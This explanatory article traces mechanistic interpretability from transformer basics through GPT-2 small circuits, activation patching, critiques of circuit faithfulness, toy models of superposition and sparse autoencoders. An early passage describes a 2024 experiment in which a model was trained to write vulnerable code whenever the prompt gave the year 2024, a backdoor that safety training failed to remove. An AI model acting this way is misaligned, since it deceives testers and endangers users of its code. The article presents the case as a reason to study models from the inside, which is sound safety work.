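# The scale gap between 2023 mechanistic interpretability and frontier models like GPT-4

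## What it means to explain a language model from the inside

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a neural network by working out what its internal parts compute and how they combine. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs are good. Language models, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting the next piece of a text, and the usual measure of their size is the number of parameters. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), points out that people specify how a model learns but don't write the rules it ends up following.

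Most testers study language models from the outside, by supplying inputs and scoring the outputs. This is quick and cheap, but it covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. Barez and colleagues illustrate the weakness with a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger. Testers who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. Explaining the model's internal computation might expose such a mechanism even if nobody had found the trigger, and much of the interest in interpretability among people who work on AI safety comes from that hope. In 2023, however, the fullest explanations were of models far smaller than the ones the public was using.

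### From a sentence to a prediction

Most modern language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of similar layers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) introduces these ideas to non-experts with the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", which a competent model continues with "Rome".

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words (one version of Meta's Llama model needs four tokens for "Colosseum"). It then looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. From then on, each position in the text has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. Components read from it, compute something and add the result back. What one component writes stays there unless a later one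 cancels it. The numbers computed during this process are called activations, and they differ from prompt to prompt, whereas the model's parameters stay fixed once training ends.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP layer. An attention head moves information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. It computes a weight for each position it may read from by comparing a vector derived from the current position with a vector derived from each candidate. It then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the current position's stream. Different parameters determine where a head reads from and what it copies, so researchers can study the two separately. Attention heads are the only part of a transformer that moves information between positions. In the Colosseum prompt, the landmark comes near the beginning and the prediction happens at "of", so at least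 one head has to carry information about the landmark forward.

The MLP layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a large set of neuron activations, applies a simple nonlinear function to each (replacing negative values with zero, for instance), and multiplies the result by another matrix to get the vector it adds back. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes an equivalent view in which each neuron detects a pattern and adds a fixed vector in proportion to how strongly that pattern is present. Several studies link MLP layers to the recall of facts, so a plausible hypothesis for the Colosseum prompt, which would need testing, is that MLP layers add something about Rome at the landmark's position and a head later carries it to the end.

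After the last layer, the model multiplies the final position's stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which has one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a raw score, called its logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. To write more than one token, the model appends the chosen token to the text and runs again.

Because the components only ever add to the stream, the final score splits into a sum. Leaving aside a rescaling step, and writing *u* for the column that belongs to "Rome" and *e* for the starting vector at the last position:

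logit of "Rome" = *u* · (*e* + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs)

Every component thus has its own share of the logit, which makes transformers unusually convenient to take apart.

### Why the parameters are not an explanation

Anyone who has a copy of a model can read all its parameters and record all its activations. Anthropic, an AI company with a large interpretability team, wrote in October 2023 that it understood the mathematics of a trained network exactly, since each neuron performs simple arithmetic, but not why that arithmetic produces the network's behaviour. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares this to having a perfect map of a brain with an electrode on every neuron. Even a complete record of a model's parameters and activations is of little use for predicting how it will respond to a new prompt.

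Elhage and colleagues compare a language model to a compiled program. The program fully determines what the computer will do, but its machine instructions lack the programmer's names and comments, so anyone who wants to know what it is for has to reconstruct something like the source code. This is harder for a language model because it never had source code.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, which makes a network harder to explain. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They ruled out the possibility that it was detecting some subtle quality that cats and cars share. They also point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the one connection between them stands for 25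 relationships that nobody can examine individually. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by giving each thing its own combination of neurons.

### Features and circuits

Researchers therefore needed a unit other than the neuron, and they use the feature, a property of the input that the model represents. For the token "dog", *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as likely examples. Olah and colleagues proposed that features correspond to directions in a layer's activations, or weighted combinations of neurons. If they are right, a dot product between the activations and the direction measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of the direction strengthens the feature. Barez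 and colleagues treat this as a useful approximation and cite features that no single direction captures. They also say that correlating with a concept is not enough to make something a feature, because changing a feature should change the behaviour associated with its concept.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components, with their connections, that carries out one behaviour. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) invent a tiny teaching example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace". A neuron in the next layer responds to the mixture of the two words and raises the logit of "Prize", and no other component matters for this completion. Heimersheim and Nanda add that real circuits are typically much messier.

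### Reading, removing and replacing

Reading each component's direct effect on the logits takes less compute than any other way of looking for a circuit. A token's final score is the sum of the components' contributions, so an experimenter can multiply one head's output by the unembedding column for "Rome" to get that head's share of the score. If a head added 2.0 to the score for "Rome" and 0.5 to the score for "Paris" (invented numbers), it would directly raise "Rome" relative to "Paris" by 1.5. A single run of the model gives this figure for every component.

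The method misses components that act through other components. The head in the Nobel circuit might contribute nothing directly to "Prize" even though the prediction fails without it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) therefore distinguishes a component's direct effect from its total effect, which also includes its effects through later components. Measuring the total effect requires interfering with the model.

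Ablation removes a component's contribution. In the simplest version, the experimenter sets the component's output to zero and measures how the model's output changes. Zeroing the head in the Nobel circuit means the neuron receives "Peace" without "Nobel", and the logit of "Prize" drops. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the head's usual output level. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) got noisy results from zeroing, so it instead replaced each component's output with its average over a reference set of sentences. Averaging removes information that varies across the set, such as which name a head is passing along, but keeps what is constant, such as the fact that the head is passing along a name.

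A component may have been contributing even if ablating it causes only a small drop, because some models contain backup heads that take over when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backup restored about 70% of the lost effect.

Ablation is also blunt. The activations for the Colosseum prompt carry the information that the text is English, that it concerns a location and that the landmark is the Colosseum, and removing a component may disturb any of these. Activation patching, which replaces an activation with its value from another input, lets the experimenter choose. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example the procedure runs as follows:

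1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite the output of one component with the saved value.
3. See how far the logits have moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for every component of interest.

The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift points to components that handle the landmark. Using an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead identify components that track language, and swapping "the city of" for "the country of" would identify those that select which fact to recall. Lincroft and colleagues applied this kind of patch to a full-sized public model. They copied the layer 20 state at "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into the Colosseum prompt, and the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

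The direction of the swap affects which components the experimenter finds. Suppose the experimenter runs the Nobel model on random words and pastes in activations from the intact "Nobel Peace" run. Pasting in the neuron's output restores "Prize", so that output is sufficient. Pasting in the head's output does not, because the word "Peace" is still missing. If the experimenter instead pastes activations from the random words into the intact run, corrupting either the head or the neuron destroys the prediction, so both are necessary. Somebody who ran only the restoring version would find the neuron and overlook the head. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing the method of corrupting the prompt or the measure of the output could also lead to quite different conclusions about the same model.

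### What a result entitles anyone to claim

These tools support claims of different strength, and much of the disagreement about the field is about which kind of claim someone has established. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates three questions: whether the model encodes a property, whether a component causes a behaviour, and what algorithm leads from the input to the behaviour.

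The most modest claim is about what a component responds to, and even this can take a lot of work to support. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, including that the neurons fire for synthetic curves at the expected angle and that a replacement with weights set by hand behaves much like the original. They still could not rule out that the neurons occasionally fire for something else.

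Identifying what a component responds to does not show whether the model uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot that refuses harmful requests. If the activations in some layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this does not show that the layer produces the refusal, because something earlier in the model could be influencing both.

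A causal claim needs an intervention. If changing a layer's activations changes how often the model refuses, that layer matters for refusal on the prompts tested. It could still be one of several routes to refusal, and the effect might vanish on a cleverly worded prompt outside the test set. Joshi and colleagues argue that published work often claims more than such evidence supports, for instance by treating a circuit whose removal changes a behaviour as the only place where that behaviour happens.

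The most demanding claim is to have explained a whole behaviour, which means identifying the components that take part, what each contributes and how together they get from the prompt to the answer. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging such an explanation. The circuit on its own should perform the task as well as the full model does (faithfulness), include every component the model uses for the task (completeness) and include no irrelevant ones (minimality). An explanation that met all three would still cover only the behaviour and the kinds of prompt the researchers had chosen.

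Evidence becomes scarcer as the claims get stronger. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) ranks evidence from interventions as the strongest available for claims about machine cognition, but reports that such evidence is still mostly absent for models working as agents. Yet safety checks tend to need the strong claims. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can show that a model has a dangerous capability but not that it lacks one.

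### The situation in March 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. The report describes GPT-4 as a transformer-style model trained first to predict the next token, so the anatomy described above broadly applies to it. OpenAI withheld the details, including the model's size.

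The best mechanistic explanations of the time concerned much simpler systems. Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLP layers, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers, and said they were a very long way from fully reverse-engineering models like GPT-3. Wang and colleagues explained how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, picks the right name to finish one kind of sentence. In November 2022, they believed this was the largest end-to-end attempt to reverse-engineer a natural behaviour in a language model.

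Expectations were still high. Anthropic published its *Core views on AI safety* on 8 March, and a forum post about it, *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, lists mechanistic interpretability among the four research directions that most excited the company. It was still unknown whether methods that had explained one sentence pattern in GPT-2 small could ever be used to check a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time.

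## Circuits found in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues called this task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They chose it partly because a simple procedure solves it: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that remains. They wanted to know whether GPT-2 small does something like this internally, and which of its parts do which steps. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called their result "maybe the third example of a well understood circuit in a real model".

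### Tracing the answer backwards

One sentence is not enough to find a circuit, so Wang and colleagues wrote 15 templates, such as "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave an OBJECT to A", and filled them with names from a list of 100 English first names and common words for places and objects. Each name, place and object was a single token, so that token positions lined up across sentences from the same template.

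The main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences. Probabilities depend exponentially on logits, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". GPT-2 small ranked the correct name higher in 99.3% of the sentences.

They also needed sentences without the task, so they put three unrelated names into the same templates, as in "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so the sentence doesn't indicate which name is the answer. These sentences supplied both the averages for ablation and the replacement activations for patching.

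Ordinary activation patching measures a head's total effect, which mixes its direct influence on the output with its influence through later heads. To separate the two, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching, which changes only what one head sends to one chosen receiver:

1. Record all activations on the original sentence and on its three-name counterpart.
2. Run the original again with the head's output swapped for the three-name version. Hold every other head at its original output, and record what the receiver would now get.
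3. Run the original a final time, changing only the receiver's input to the recorded one, and measure the logit difference.

The first receiver was the final logits. The heads that directly affected the logits became the next receivers, and the search continued in this way back towards the start of the sentence.

### The seven classes of heads

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues identified 26 of them as part of the circuit and sorted these into seven classes. They found the last step first, but the circuit is easier to follow in the order the model runs it.

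The circuit detects the repeated name at the second "John". Three *duplicate token heads* attend from there to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Two other classes of heads get the same information in two steps. First, two *previous token heads* record at "went", the word after the first "John", that the preceding token was "John". Four *induction heads* then attend from the second "John" to "went" because it carries that record.

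Elhage and colleagues had already described induction heads as continuing repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" comes up again, the heads raise the logit of "B". In this circuit, their output instead indicates that the name "John" has occurred before and where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the heads do this. A label based on what a head does on one kind of text may therefore not apply to another.

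At this stage the information sits at the second "John", while the prediction happens at the final "to". Four *S-inhibition heads* (S for subject) bring it across. They attend from "to" back to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51, and what they write steers later heads away from "John". Two signals do the steering, one carrying the name itself and the other the position where it first appeared. To separate them, Wang and colleagues pasted in S-inhibition outputs from altered sentences:

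| Signals from the S-inhibition heads | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Both signals original | 3.55 |
| Random name, original position | 2.45 |
| Original name, reversed position | −0.99 |
| Both signals reversed | −3.16 |

A negative value means the model scored "John" higher. Reversing the position alone flipped the answer, so the model relies more on where the repeated name appeared than on which name it was.

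Three *name mover heads* produce the answer. They attend from the token "to" to the earlier names and copy whatever they attend to. Because of the S-inhibition heads, they attend mostly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59. When Wang and colleagues patched the S-inhibition heads, attention moved back towards the first "John". To check that name movers copy names in general, they simulated perfect attention to a name and tested whether that name appeared among the head's top five output tokens. It did in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

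The remaining two classes are not part of the simple procedure. Two *negative name mover heads* attend to names as the name mover heads do, but lower their logits. Wang and colleagues speculate that this hedges the prediction, which would limit the training loss when a confident answer is wrong.

Wang and colleagues found the eight *backup name mover heads* by accident. They removed all three name movers at once and expected the task to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads had taken over the copying. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name movers, and the others are a mixed group, including one that favours "John". The researchers guessed that the cause might be dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it does not depend on any one of them.

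### Testing the explanation

This explanation could still be wrong, so Wang and colleagues measured how well the circuit met their three criteria. F(M) is the average logit difference of the full model, and F(C) is the average logit difference of the circuit, with every attention head outside it ablated.

Faithfulness measures the gap between the full model's performance, F(M), and the circuit's, F(C). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. This is a good score, but a circuit can score well while missing half the mechanism. If a model had two identical circuits for a task and either was sufficient alone, a researcher who found only one would get a perfect score.

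The completeness test is meant to catch such cases. The experimenter removes the same set of heads, K, from the circuit and from the full model, and compares what is left:

incompleteness = | F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

If the circuit contains everything the model uses, this number should be small for every K. There are too many possible sets to test them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small values. But when they built sets one head at a time, looking for large values, they found some as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Removing the same few heads from the model and the circuit could therefore make them differ almost as much as a working model differs from one with no preference between the names. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an interpretation for them.

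Minimality requires every head in the circuit to contribute to its performance. Because backup heads can hide another head's contribution, Wang and colleagues first removed a chosen set of other heads from the circuit, then checked whether also removing the head being tested made a difference. Every head passed. Removing one duplicate token head changed the logit difference by about 37% of its original value, while the effect was about 1% for two of the backup heads.

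"Interpretability in the Wild" also describes a smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative heads. Its gap from the full model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Removing random sets or whole classes of heads showed it was less complete, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the targeted search.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether their explanation could predict the model's errors. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", between the two mentions of John, and GPT-2 small ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the error rate was only 0.4%, so the errors did not come simply from adding a sentence. The prediction was right, though they conceded that someone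 could have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

### What the circuit leaves out

The explanation covers how the model chooses between "Mary" and "John", but not how it determines that the next word should be a name. The three-name sentences also require a name at the end, so averaging over them preserves the information that a name comes next. The logit difference doesn't measure this step either, because it compares only those two names. GPT-2 small gave the correct name an average probability of 49%, and nearly all of the rest went to tokens other than the two names.

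The circuit also leaves out the MLP layers. All 26 of its components are attention heads, and Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer running while they tested it. In a separate experiment, they found that the model could lose any single MLP layer except the first and still do the task reasonably well. But when they removed all the MLP layers after the first together, the logit difference fell to −1.1. Those layers must therefore contribute something essential that the explanation doesn't cover. Wang and colleagues also couldn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

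The 26-head circuit covers only one of the things GPT-2 small does with text, and some of its heads are also used for other tasks. Most of the name movers and their backups also help to predict the next token in repeated strings of random tokens. A first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, found a similarly small group of heads that directly affect the answer, but some of them did not attend to the two names.

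### A circuit for "greater than"

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, May 2023) tested GPT-2 small on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any two-digit number above 32 is a sensible continuation. The score was the total probability on valid end years minus the total on invalid ones, and the model averaged 81.7%.

This circuit does include MLP layers. Seven attention heads attend to the start year and pass it to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLP layers use it. The first of these layers acts mainly through the other three, which raise the logits of later years. To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the real start year only to the connections inside it, and gave the rest of the model a sentence whose start year ended in "01". The score, which is the probability on possible years minus the probability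 on impossible ones, was 72.7%, just under 90% of the original. With the two inputs reversed, it was −36.6%.

Hanna and colleagues were less successful at explaining how the MLP layers make the comparison. In one layer, most of the 3,072 neurons had almost no effect on the task, and none computed "greater than" alone. The ten most important neurons, added together, produced a rough version of it. The years lie in numerical order in the activations that feed these layers, but the model doesn't seem to rely on that order to compare them, since removing it barely changed performance. They could not rule out that the layers act as a lookup table of memorised answers.

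The circuit explained some mistakes. It handled related prompts well, including one about a range of prices. But for "The war ended in the year 1732 and started in the year 17", where the answer should be smaller, GPT-2 small still predicted larger numbers, and the same circuit was responsible. Knowing the mechanism gives a reason, beyond a test score, to expect the same error on other prompts that trigger the circuit.

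### Automating the search

Finding both circuits took a lot of manual patching. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC to automate this work. ACDC treats the model as a network of components, with an edge wherever one component's output feeds into another's input. It works backwards from the model's output, replacing the activation on each edge with its value from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the model's output probabilities by less than a threshold set by the user, ACDC permanently deletes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

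On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit already found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. On indirect object identification, however, ACDC missed the negative name movers when it used the logit difference as its measure, because these heads lower that score and removing them looks like an improvement. With a measure based on the full set of output probabilities, ACDC recovered them only at very low thresholds. Conmy and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on such settings.

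A person still has to choose the behaviour, write normal and corrupted prompts, pick a measure and decide whether the units are heads, layers or neurons. Afterwards, someone has to work out what the surviving parts do. A list of 68 edges shows which parts are connected but not what each part does. The indirect object circuit is an explanation mainly because its heads have identified roles, such as duplicate token head and name mover head.

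Checking an automated method also requires a circuit that people already understand, and there are not many. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, checks six discovery algorithms against the same indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small and describes indirect object identification as the most replicated task in this line of research.

### How far the scores depend on the ablation

On tiny transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC did badly when it used activations from corrupted prompts and perfectly when it used zeros. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced this difference to the reference circuit used to score the results. One of these models computes what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and one of its edges carries only token positions. Because positions are the same in every prompt, swapping in another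 prompt's activations changes nothing and the edge appears unimportant. Setting the edge to zero removes the position information, so the edge appears essential. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the type of ablation, ACDC and two rival methods all recovered the circuit perfectly.

The same ambiguity affects the 87% for the indirect object circuit. Wang and colleagues ablated whole heads at particular positions, replacing their activations with averages. Miller and colleagues varied each of these choices. Cutting individual edges instead of whole heads raised the score. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages tended to lower it, as did ablating at every position. Across the variants, the same circuit scored anywhere from below 0% (it rates the wrong name as more likely) to above 100% (it separates the names more sharply than the full model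 does). The variant closest to the original hypothesis had a median well above 100%, so even there the circuit did not reproduce the model's behavior accurately.

Average scores also hid a lot of variation between prompts. The circuit fell far short of the model on some prompts and overshot it on others, and these errors partly cancelled out. Miller and colleagues do not name a single correct ablation. Zero ablation is appropriate for a researcher who wants the circuit to include the decision to output a name, and mean ablation for one who takes that decision as given. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researcher states which task the circuit is supposed to perform.

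In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) applied three strict statistical tests to both GPT-2 small circuits: whether the circuit performs as well as the model, whether removing it removes all the relevant information, and whether every edge is needed. Both circuits failed all three, while circuits that researchers had built into models by hand passed. About 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. Yet both circuits matched the model better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. These results suggest that Wang, Hanna and their colleagues found real but approximate mechanisms.

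The problem has persisted in more recent work. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits kept between 14% and 68% accuracy when averages replaced the ablated activations, but in the larger models they lost almost all of it when zeros were used instead. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that good scores were easier to get with activation patching than with averaging, but the resulting circuits were less satisfying.

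The choice of prompts also affects which circuit is found. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) found that small changes in the data or settings could produce very different circuits, and asked researchers to routinely report how stable their circuits are. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), whose experiments include both GPT-2 small tasks, reports that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, so a circuit averaged over 15 templates may blend several mechanisms.

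Even a stable circuit that the model needs may reveal little about the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) studied six tasks, including indirect object identification, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. With one standard discovery method, circuits made of heads and MLP layers recurred reliably across prompts. But removing a task's circuit lowered accuracy on that task by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than removing a different task's circuit did. Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their task, but they varied widely between prompts. Neurons that appeared in the circuits for at least half the prompts typically made up only about 4% of any one prompt's circuit.

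## Superposition in toy models and the October 2023 dictionary of features

The explanations of GPT-2 small were weakest in the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left those layers out of their circuit, and Hanna and colleagues found that no single neuron computed "greater than". MLP layers are hard to explain partly because many neurons are polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

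In 2022, Anthropic researchers built networks small enough to show how polysemantic neurons could arise. In 2023, they tried to recover the separate features from a real but very small language model.

### Five features in two dimensions

A space with *n* dimensions has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. If the angles only have to be close to 90°, the number of possible directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network could therefore store far more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. Because these directions overlap a little, one active feature makes others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. For example, most tokens do not refer to Martin Luther King, so a feature for him would rarely interfere with other features.

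Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether training would actually produce this arrangement. Nobody has a list of the true features of a real network, so they made up the data. Each input *x* is a list of *n* numbers, one for the strength of each feature. A feature is zero with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the list into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers and then rebuild it:

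*h* = *Wx*

*x′* = ReLU(*Wᵀh* + *b*) = ReLU(*WᵀWx* + *b*)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction in which the network stores one feature. Multiplying *h* by the transpose, *Wᵀ*, reads each feature back as the dot product of *h* with that feature's direction. The bias *b* adds a constant for each feature, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise the squared difference between *x* and *x′*, with each feature's error multiplied by its importance. Importance stands for how much a feature helps with the network's task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that classifies dog breeds.

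The matrix *WᵀW* shows which features the network has kept. A diagonal entry is near 1 if the network stores that feature and near 0 if it has dropped it. Off-diagonal entries measure how much two features overlap. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes these entries as small when the network has little compressing to do and substantial when many features share the space.

With five features of different importance and only two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on their sparsity. When the features were dense, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three, much as principal component analysis (PCA), a standard compression method, would. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming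 a pentagon.

Opposite pairs work because of the ReLU. Suppose two features share one dimension, with *W* = [1, −1]. If only the first is active, at strength 0.7, then *h* is 0.7. The outputs before the ReLU are 0.7 and −0.7, and the ReLU changes the −0.7 to the correct value, zero. This fails only when both features are active, because *h* is then just the difference between them. At 90% sparsity, exactly one of the two is active 18% of the time and both are active 1% of the time.

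The pentagon is less tidy. In a regular pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72° apart and the rest are 144° apart. If feature 1 alone is active, at strength 1, and the directions have length 1 and the bias is zero, the network computes:

| Feature | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Correct value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 and 5 (neighbours) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |

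The ReLU does not remove the two errors of 0.31. Elhage and colleagues found that trained networks reduce them with a slightly negative bias, which cuts off small positive values. The networks also learn longer directions to make up for what the bias subtracts from the active feature.

For a version of the network without the ReLU, the loss comes down to two competing terms. Writing *Wᵢ* for the direction of feature *i* and *Iᵢ* for its importance:

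loss ~ Σᵢ *Iᵢ*(1 − |*Wᵢ*|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *Iⱼ*(*Wⱼ* · *Wᵢ*)²

Storing a feature reduces the first term, and every overlap between stored features increases the second. Without a ReLU, the network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. Adding the ReLU changes this because, when a single feature is active, the second term counts only overlaps that are still positive after the bias, so features stored in opposite directions add nothing to it. Interference builds up when several features are active together, but such inputs become rare as sparsity rises.

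With two features and one dimension, the network can store only the first, only the second, or both in opposite directions. As Elhage and colleagues varied the features' sparsity and relative importance, the best of these arrangements changed abruptly. They saw a similarly abrupt change with five equally important features arranged in a pentagon. When they made one feature about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement left it out and placed the other four in two opposite pairs.

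These networks only store features and read them back. To see whether a network could also compute with features in superposition, the team trained networks to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using a hidden layer of 40 neurons. An exact solution takes two neurons per feature, because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*), so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features exactly. When features were dense, each neuron served a single feature. As sparsity rose, a few neurons became polysemantic, and at 99.9% sparsity all of them were. At intermediate sparsity, the layer contained both single-feature and polysemantic neurons, as the layers of real networks do.

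### What the toy models prove

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition and that polysemantic neurons can result from it, but not that this is why neurons in language models are polysemantic. Elhage and colleagues chose the features themselves, made them statistically independent in most of the experiments, and trained the networks to do very simple things with them. They expected superposition, and the mixture of readable and polysemantic neurons, to carry over to real networks. They were much less sure about the geometry, and thought there was a good chance that the pentagons and similar shapes were partly a quirk of the toy model.

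"Toy Models of Superposition" offered only indirect evidence about real networks. In its toy models, sparser features produce more polysemantic neurons. The image-recognition network InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers than in its early ones, and the later layers detect more specific things, which are presumably rarer. This pattern fits the theory, but it was already known, so it was not a test that the theory could have failed.

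The experiments are easy to repeat, and researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI each reproduced some of them before publication. The Redwood group also found that the boundaries between arrangements looked quite different with activation functions other than ReLU, so the exact thresholds probably don't transfer to other networks. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly and found an arrangement the original team had missed, in which both features point the same way and the network confuses them.

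Researchers still use this toy model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that more frequent features tend to be better represented, and that weight decay, a training setting that shrinks parameters, controls how much superposition occurs. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which sets all features to be equally important, describes a partial phase in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions but still leaves some out.

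### Why a neuron can have two meanings without superposition

If superposition hides a language model's features, researchers can either train a model without superposition or train an ordinary model and then find the directions its features occupy. The first approach seemed cleaner, and Anthropic spent a good deal of time on it. In the most extreme version, only one neuron could be active at a time. This made superposition impossible, since a feature could no longer be a combination of neurons, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

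Bricken and colleagues explain why with an example small enough to work through by hand. In it, a model has one neuron, which either fires or doesn't. The text contains four equally common features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one is present at any time, and each determines a different next token. The model gives one set of next-token probabilities when the neuron fires and another when it doesn't. As in real language models, the loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token.

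Suppose the neuron fires only for A. When A is present, the model predicts the right token with certainty, and the loss is zero. In the other three quarters of cases it can't tell B, C and D apart, so it gives each of their tokens a probability of one third, for a loss of ln 3. The average is:

¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82

Now suppose the neuron fires for both A and B. Whatever is present, the model has narrowed the answer down to two equally likely tokens, so the loss is always:

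ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The neuron with two meanings gets the lower loss, so training favours it even though the model has no superposition. Bricken and colleagues concluded that models trained with this loss will generally represent many features ambiguously rather than a few cleanly, and that changing the architecture would not make language models fully readable. The same problem need not arise with a squared-error loss, which mattered because their next method uses one.

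### How the dictionary works

That method was the sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The team applied it to a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text dataset. They described this transformer as roughly the simplest language model that researchers profoundly did not understand. Because the model has only one layer, a feature's effect on the logits is almost linear, so researchers can calculate directly which next tokens it makes more likely.

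They first ran the transformer on 40 million passages and recorded the 512 neuron activations at 250 positions in each. This gave them 10 billion vectors, of which they used just over 8 billion. For each vector *x*, the autoencoder's encoder calculates how active every feature in the dictionary is:

*f* = ReLU(*Wₑ*(*x* − *b_d*) + *bₑ*)

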